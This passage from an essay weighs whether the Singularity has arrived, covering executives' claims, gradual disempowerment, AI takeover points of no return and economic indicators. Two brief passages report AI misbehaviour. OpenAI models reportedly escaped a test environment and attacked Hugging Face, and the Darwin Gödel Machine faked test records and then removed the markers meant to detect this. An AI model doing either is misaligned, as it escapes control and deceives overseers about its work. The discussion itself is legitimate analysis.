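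Life may also still look normal because people haven't yet used what they have. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied to Altman that people get used to strange things remarkably quickly and leave most of the possibilities untouched. He admitted that even he hadn't found time to work out everything he could do with the latest models. Organisations are slower still. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) points out that companies have to redesign how they work, governments have to develop expertise, and workers have to decide when to trust the systems. An intelligence explosion inside the laboratories could therefore take a long time to change daily life.

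Research on the subject also lags. If combining people and AI gives the best results in a field for only 18 months, and a careful experiment takes two years to run and publish, the proof that the combination was superhuman will come out after people have stopped improving the results. Mowshowitz thinks many fields are already going through the same stages as chess. He suggests that doctors who overrule the AI in medical diagnosis arguably already make the results worse.

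### Losing control before anything looks different

People could also lose the ability to change course before they see any dramatic effects. Daniel Kokotajlo (2020), in *The date of AI Takeover*, argues that people who want to reduce the risks from AI should care about the day they can no longer do so, which may come years before AI visibly runs anything. He gives three examples:

- A superhuman AI is still confined, but nobody knows how to make its goals safe, and competitors who can't be persuaded in time are about to build and release their own.
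- Weaker AI systems spread through the economy and make so much money that political opposition blocks any attempt to slow down.
- AI is good at persuasion and not much else, but it has made public debate so tribal that governments and AI projects no longer take the risks seriously.

Only the confined AI in this list is superhuman. A point of no return can therefore come before the Singularity, or without one, so the two need different definitions. Kokotajlo also allows that people may lose their influence gradually and may have begun to lose it years ago. In that case, any single date for the point of no return is a convenient approximation. If people's influence falls steadily from 100 per cent to zero over 20 years, the date depends on whether we count 50 per cent or 10 per cent as too late.

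Hutter thought in 2012 that a singularity might already be unavoidable, because politicians find it so hard to resist technology and market forces. He compared society to a spaceship that could in principle escape from near an event horizon but has engines too weak to do it. People with the same facts can therefore disagree about whether society has passed the point of no return, because they can disagree about how much freedom it has to act.

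*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes in more detail how people might lose control without any sudden event. It argues that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because they need people as workers and taxpayers. Once AI can do the work better or more cheaply, firms that keep people in charge lose business to firms that don't. A state that lives on taxes from AI profits has less reason to represent its citizens. Companies that profit can spend their new wealth influencing the policies and opinions that might have stopped them.

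Rapid growth could hide all this. Workers in the United States receive about 60 per cent of national income. Suppose the economy grows tenfold while their share falls to 12 per cent. Their total pay still doubles, so many of them may feel better off. Economists would see the fall in labour's share, however, because they measure it regularly and it has stayed near 60 per cent for over a century, so the change would stand out. The argument of Kulveit and colleagues better explains why people might fail to stop the change than why they might fail to notice it.

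### Why somebody would probably notice

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kulveit and colleagues for including feedback that makes disempowerment more likely but none that holds it back. He expects people to notice what is happening, interpret it, form coalitions and fight over it. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's metaphor that a technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through. On this view, a society that slides into disempowerment without serious opposition would be very unusual.

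According to Klainerman, when the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon accused AI companies of risking human extinction in September 2026, his thread received more than 170 million views within days, and politicians began to talk about federal oversight. This shows that people notice warnings, but they could still overlook a crossing that nobody warned them about.

People could also react to a crossing that hasn't happened. Jedlička cites the sociologist Robert Merton's example of a sound bank that fails because its customers believe it is failing and withdraw their money. In the same way, he thinks, people who expect a technological singularity might cause a "social singularity", a break in society brought on by anticipating the threshold. A historian who dated the Singularity by the upheaval might then choose a year when no system was superhuman.

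Mathematicians can detect superhuman work unusually well because they keep lists of unsolved problems. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carries a million-dollar prize. Klainerman reports that as many as 10,000 AI agents worked on it. When OpenAI released hundreds more manuscripts in October, the mathematician Hugo Duminil-Copin said the release had "annihilated" his field.

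Mathematicians noticed within days, but had more trouble understanding what had happened. Klainerman accepts that many of the results are correct, but complains that AI can produce papers much faster than people can check them or work out where the ideas came from. He also thinks the Navier–Stokes solution describes highly unphysical flows and teaches little about real fluids. Most fields have no public list of unsolved problems, so a similar change in management or teaching might take much longer to detect.

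Economic data could reveal a Singularity that nobody had announced. Hutter quotes an estimate by Hanson that the world economy doubled every 250,000 years before farming and every 900 years after farming began, and has doubled every 15 years since the Industrial Revolution. Hanson expected that superhuman machines might shorten the doubling time to a month or even a week. An economy that doubled every month would grow 4,096-fold in a year, which nobody could overlook.

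National figures would show the beginning late, though. Suppose an industry that makes up 0.1 per cent of the economy starts to double every year while everything else grows by 3 per cent. In the first year, it adds about a tenth of a percentage point to growth, which is easy to miss. Its contribution reaches one point after about three and a half years and ten points after about seven. The industry's own accounts would show the change in the first year, so economists would need to look there to catch it early.

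In the 1998 email debate, Damien Sullivan suggested that people might dissolve into "an inhuman soup of thinking abilities" while an economist recorded only a modest rise in national output. This could happen because output measures what people buy and sell, and someone could change profoundly without buying or selling much more.

### Claims that it happened long ago

In a message headed "been there, done that", Sullivan wrote, "As far as superhuman accomplishments and beings go the Singularity happened already". He argued that language, writing, money and law already let people combine into companies that can do things no individual mind can grasp. He thought the market worked a little like a liquid. It formed a huge war machine in the 1940s and part of it formed a Moon programme in the 1960s, and both mostly dissolved when people no longer wanted them. He expected direct links between brains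 to be revolutionary for individuals but to change little above the human level beyond making it more efficient.

This claim depends on counting any organisation as superhuman if it can do something no single person could, however slowly it developed. That definition makes the Singularity very old and fairly uninteresting. A group of hunters can surround an animal, which one hunter can't do alone, but nobody thinks the first hunting party began an era in which forecasts stopped working. Sullivan's better point is that a superhuman system can be hard to recognise from the inside. Employees know their company exists, but they seldom think of it as a mind.

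The statistician Cosma Shalizi (2010), in *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone*, preferred the industrial revolution, which he thought was over by the end of 1918. His checklist includes:

- unpredictable exponential growth in technology
- a profoundly disorienting change in human life
- the end of the old constraints of space and time
- the fusion of humanity and machines
- vast, inhuman systems of communication and control, by which he meant markets and bureaucracies

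This is convincing on several of the looser meanings of "singularity". By Hanson's estimates, the economy's doubling time fell from 900 years to 15, so growth became 60 times as fast. But Shalizi described markets and bureaucracies as "not even intelligent, as we experience intelligence", so by his own account his candidate doesn't meet Vinge's definition. He and Sullivan considered much the same institutions and disagreed about whether they had any intelligence. If two informed people can disagree about this two centuries later, people living through a Singularity might well disagree about it too.

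They also might not agree on when it ended. The economic historian Brad DeLong, who endorses Shalizi's idea, divides the change into a stage from about 1750 to 1870 that opened up the possibilities and another from 1870 to 2010 that set the patterns of later life. The second stage ends 92 years after Shalizi's date. People at the time could hardly miss the factories and railways, but later generations decided that these changes formed a single event, and the phrase "industrial revolution" became common only in the 1880s.

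Yudkowsky's claim that "we passed the point of no return in 1996" uses a different definition. He meant only that humanity already had the resources for a Singularity. He allowed ten years for a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project running on the Internet's computers, but thought five would be enough with computing power equal to a human brain. The Singularity would follow between an hour and a year later.

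His estimate was probably much too optimistic. Nobody gave him the project, so nobody tested the claim directly. But AI companies have since spent far more than his estimate implied, on computers far more powerful than those of 1998, and 28 years later people still dispute whether the result qualifies.

### Altman and Musk

The recent claims come from people who run AI companies. Altman opened his 2025 essay with "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." The journalist Jeremy Kahn (2025), in *Past the event horizon?*, took this to mean that AI had begun to improve itself, and thought Altman might be right. His evidence was the Darwin Gödel Machine, the program that rewrites its own coding software. It makes one change at a time and keeps an archive of the working versions, so later versions can build on any of them. After 80 rounds, its score had risen from 20 to 50 per cent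 on one coding test and from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on another. The improvements still worked when the researchers swapped the underlying language model, a good sign that they were general.

Altman was more careful. He wrote that researchers who use AI to build better AI are running a "larval version" of recursive self-improvement, which isn't the same as an AI that updates its own code without help. So his claim needs only weak feedback from AI to AI research, much weaker than a runaway requires. Chip designers who used software to design faster chips would have met a similar standard decades ago.

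The essay also contains an argument that works against its opening. Altman wrote that exponential progress "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards". This is true, and it means that the curve looks the same from every point on it. At any date, something that doubles every year is 1,024 times larger than it was ten years earlier and 1,024 times smaller than it will be ten years later. The shape of the curve therefore can't show that anyone has just passed an event horizon, so Altman needed other evidence to place one in 2025.

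Altman found it surprising that the world was still so normal. Mowshowitz answered that the world wouldn't look weird until superintelligence was built, however close it was, and called the present the calm before the storm. Altman also expected people in the 2030s to go on loving their families and swimming in lakes. Mowshowitz pointed out that people did these things in 1000 BCE, so they would be consistent with almost any future in which people survive. This seems right, which makes normal daily life poor evidence either for a gentle Singularity or against any Singularity at all.

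In July 2026, Altman went further, saying on a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity". *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) discusses the remark alongside an incident in which OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Brian Jackson, a director at Info-Tech Research Group, replied that the models were still pursuing a task people had given them and that OpenAI could shut them down. He thought a Singularity would also require AI that set its own goals and could sustain itself.

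Jackson's reply is a good answer to the claim that a separate machine has taken over, but it doesn't rule out a Singularity through integration, because people in a superhuman coupled system might still set every goal. Quiroz-Gutierrez notices a more general difficulty. Kurzweil expects an unmistakable break, whereas in Altman's version the transformation begins while life seems normal and people remain in control. Each new capability could then count as further evidence that the Singularity has arrived, and it is hard to say what would count as evidence against it.

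Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, has made a series of similar statements:

- In February 2025, as Klainerman records, he said that humanity was "on the event horizon of the singularity".
- In January 2026, LaPresse (2026) reported him saying that people had entered it, and that it was "a point of no return, similar to an event horizon".
- At the end of that month, he reacted to Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, with "Just the very early stages of the singularity", according to Fortune (2026).
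- In July 2026, he wrote: "AI is already superhuman at many things. We are in the Singularity."

The reason given in the July statement is too weak. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic, but the usual standard is superiority across most intellectual work, not just at many things. The January statement needs evidence that people can no longer turn back. LaPresse reports that Musk pointed to exponential growth in AI, but exponential growth can still stop if people stop paying for it.

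His record is another reason for caution. In 2024 he predicted artificial general intelligence by 2025, then moved the date to 2026 (Electrek, 2026). He also made the January remarks as xAI closed a $20 billion funding round, and both he and Altman benefit if investors believe that something historic is under way. None of this makes their claims false, but it means we shouldn't rely on their word. Others in the industry are more cautious. Axios reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind speaks of "the foothills of the singularity".

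In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complained that none of these executives had defined the word, and tried several definitions himself. People haven't merged with AI through brain implants. They can still switch AI off, and he thinks greed is the main reason they don't. By his count, current systems could do no more than two of the ten tasks he had listed in a bet about AI matching the best humans. The list is a reasonable test of Good's ultraintelligent machine, though others might score the systems more generously. Marcus doubts that later generations will identify any single moment as the Singularity.

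For the version that includes people, the most relevant claim in Altman's essay is that scientists say AI has made them two or three times as productive. Hanson objected, in an exchange that Mowshowitz quotes, that their wages should then have doubled or tripled. Mowshowitz put the objection to an AI model, which listed reasons for wages to lag, such as fixed contracts, and suggested a pay rise of perhaps 10 per cent.

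Another problem with using wages as a test is that they might not rise even if every scientist can do three times as much. If employers don't want three times as much research, the price of research falls. The productivity claim is weak because it relies on scientists' reports of their own productivity. Even if it is accurate, working three times as fast falls far short of clearly outperforming the best unaided people across most intellectual work. None of these claims shows that coupled systems have reached that level.

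### Vinge's symptoms in 2026

In his 1998 replies, Vinge suggested some signs to watch for, including a turn to unpredictable, biological methods in large software systems. Engineers have since largely made that turn by training neural networks. Vinge guessed that within 10 or 15 years, engineers might best describe the most powerful systems in animal terms. He also thought people would accept some animal unpredictability where lives were at stake, as they had with dogs like Lassie.

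The Darwin Gödel Machine fits his description well. It sometimes produced false records of tests it hadn't run. When the researchers rewarded it for doing this less, some versions removed the markers used to detect the problem, as Kahn describes. This may resemble animal training more than engineering. But Vinge offered biological methods as a clue to where things were heading, so their use doesn't show that the crossing has happened.

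He told Sandberg that another symptom would be that research organisations no longer had crippling shortages of scientists, engineers and other people who speed up growth. This hasn't clearly happened. In June 2025, Altman claimed that Meta was offering AI researchers signing bonuses of $100 million. In August 2026, Axios reported that Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, and several top researchers were leaving for a new company that aims to automate research. It also reported that OpenAI had recruited Lilian Weng to lead its work on self-improving AI. Companies that compete this hard for researchers presumably don't think machines can replace them yet.

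However, we might expect a shortage of researchers if people and machines were becoming superhuman together. If a good researcher with a thousand AI agents can do the work of a large department, that researcher becomes more valuable, and companies bid more for the few who are best at working this way. The shortage is therefore evidence against a Singularity in which machines no longer need people, but not against one that comes through the integration of people and machines.

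Vinge's remaining symptom was true, lasting technological unemployment, as opposed to jobs moving between sectors. Marcus cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that large employers, after mostly holding back on hiring, now want to add at least a modest number of people. Some executives gave AI's costs and limitations as the reason, and others wanted to rehire people after layoffs. This counts against the idea that AI has already made most workers unnecessary, though hiring plans are weaker evidence than economy-wide employment figures.

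Those figures can mislead too. Suppose AI eliminates 5 per cent of jobs every year and each person affected takes six months to find another. This adds 2.5 percentage points to unemployment for as long as it continues, although nobody is out of work permanently. To tell this apart from Vinge's symptom, economists would have to track how long individual workers stay unemployed. The figures can also mislead in the other direction, because companies can shrink by not replacing people who leave, so young people looking for a first job may suffer before anyone is laid off.

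Even lasting unemployment would mainly be evidence of machines that work without people. If the Singularity came through integration, many people might keep their jobs because the combined system still depended on them, so someone waiting for mass unemployment would miss it.
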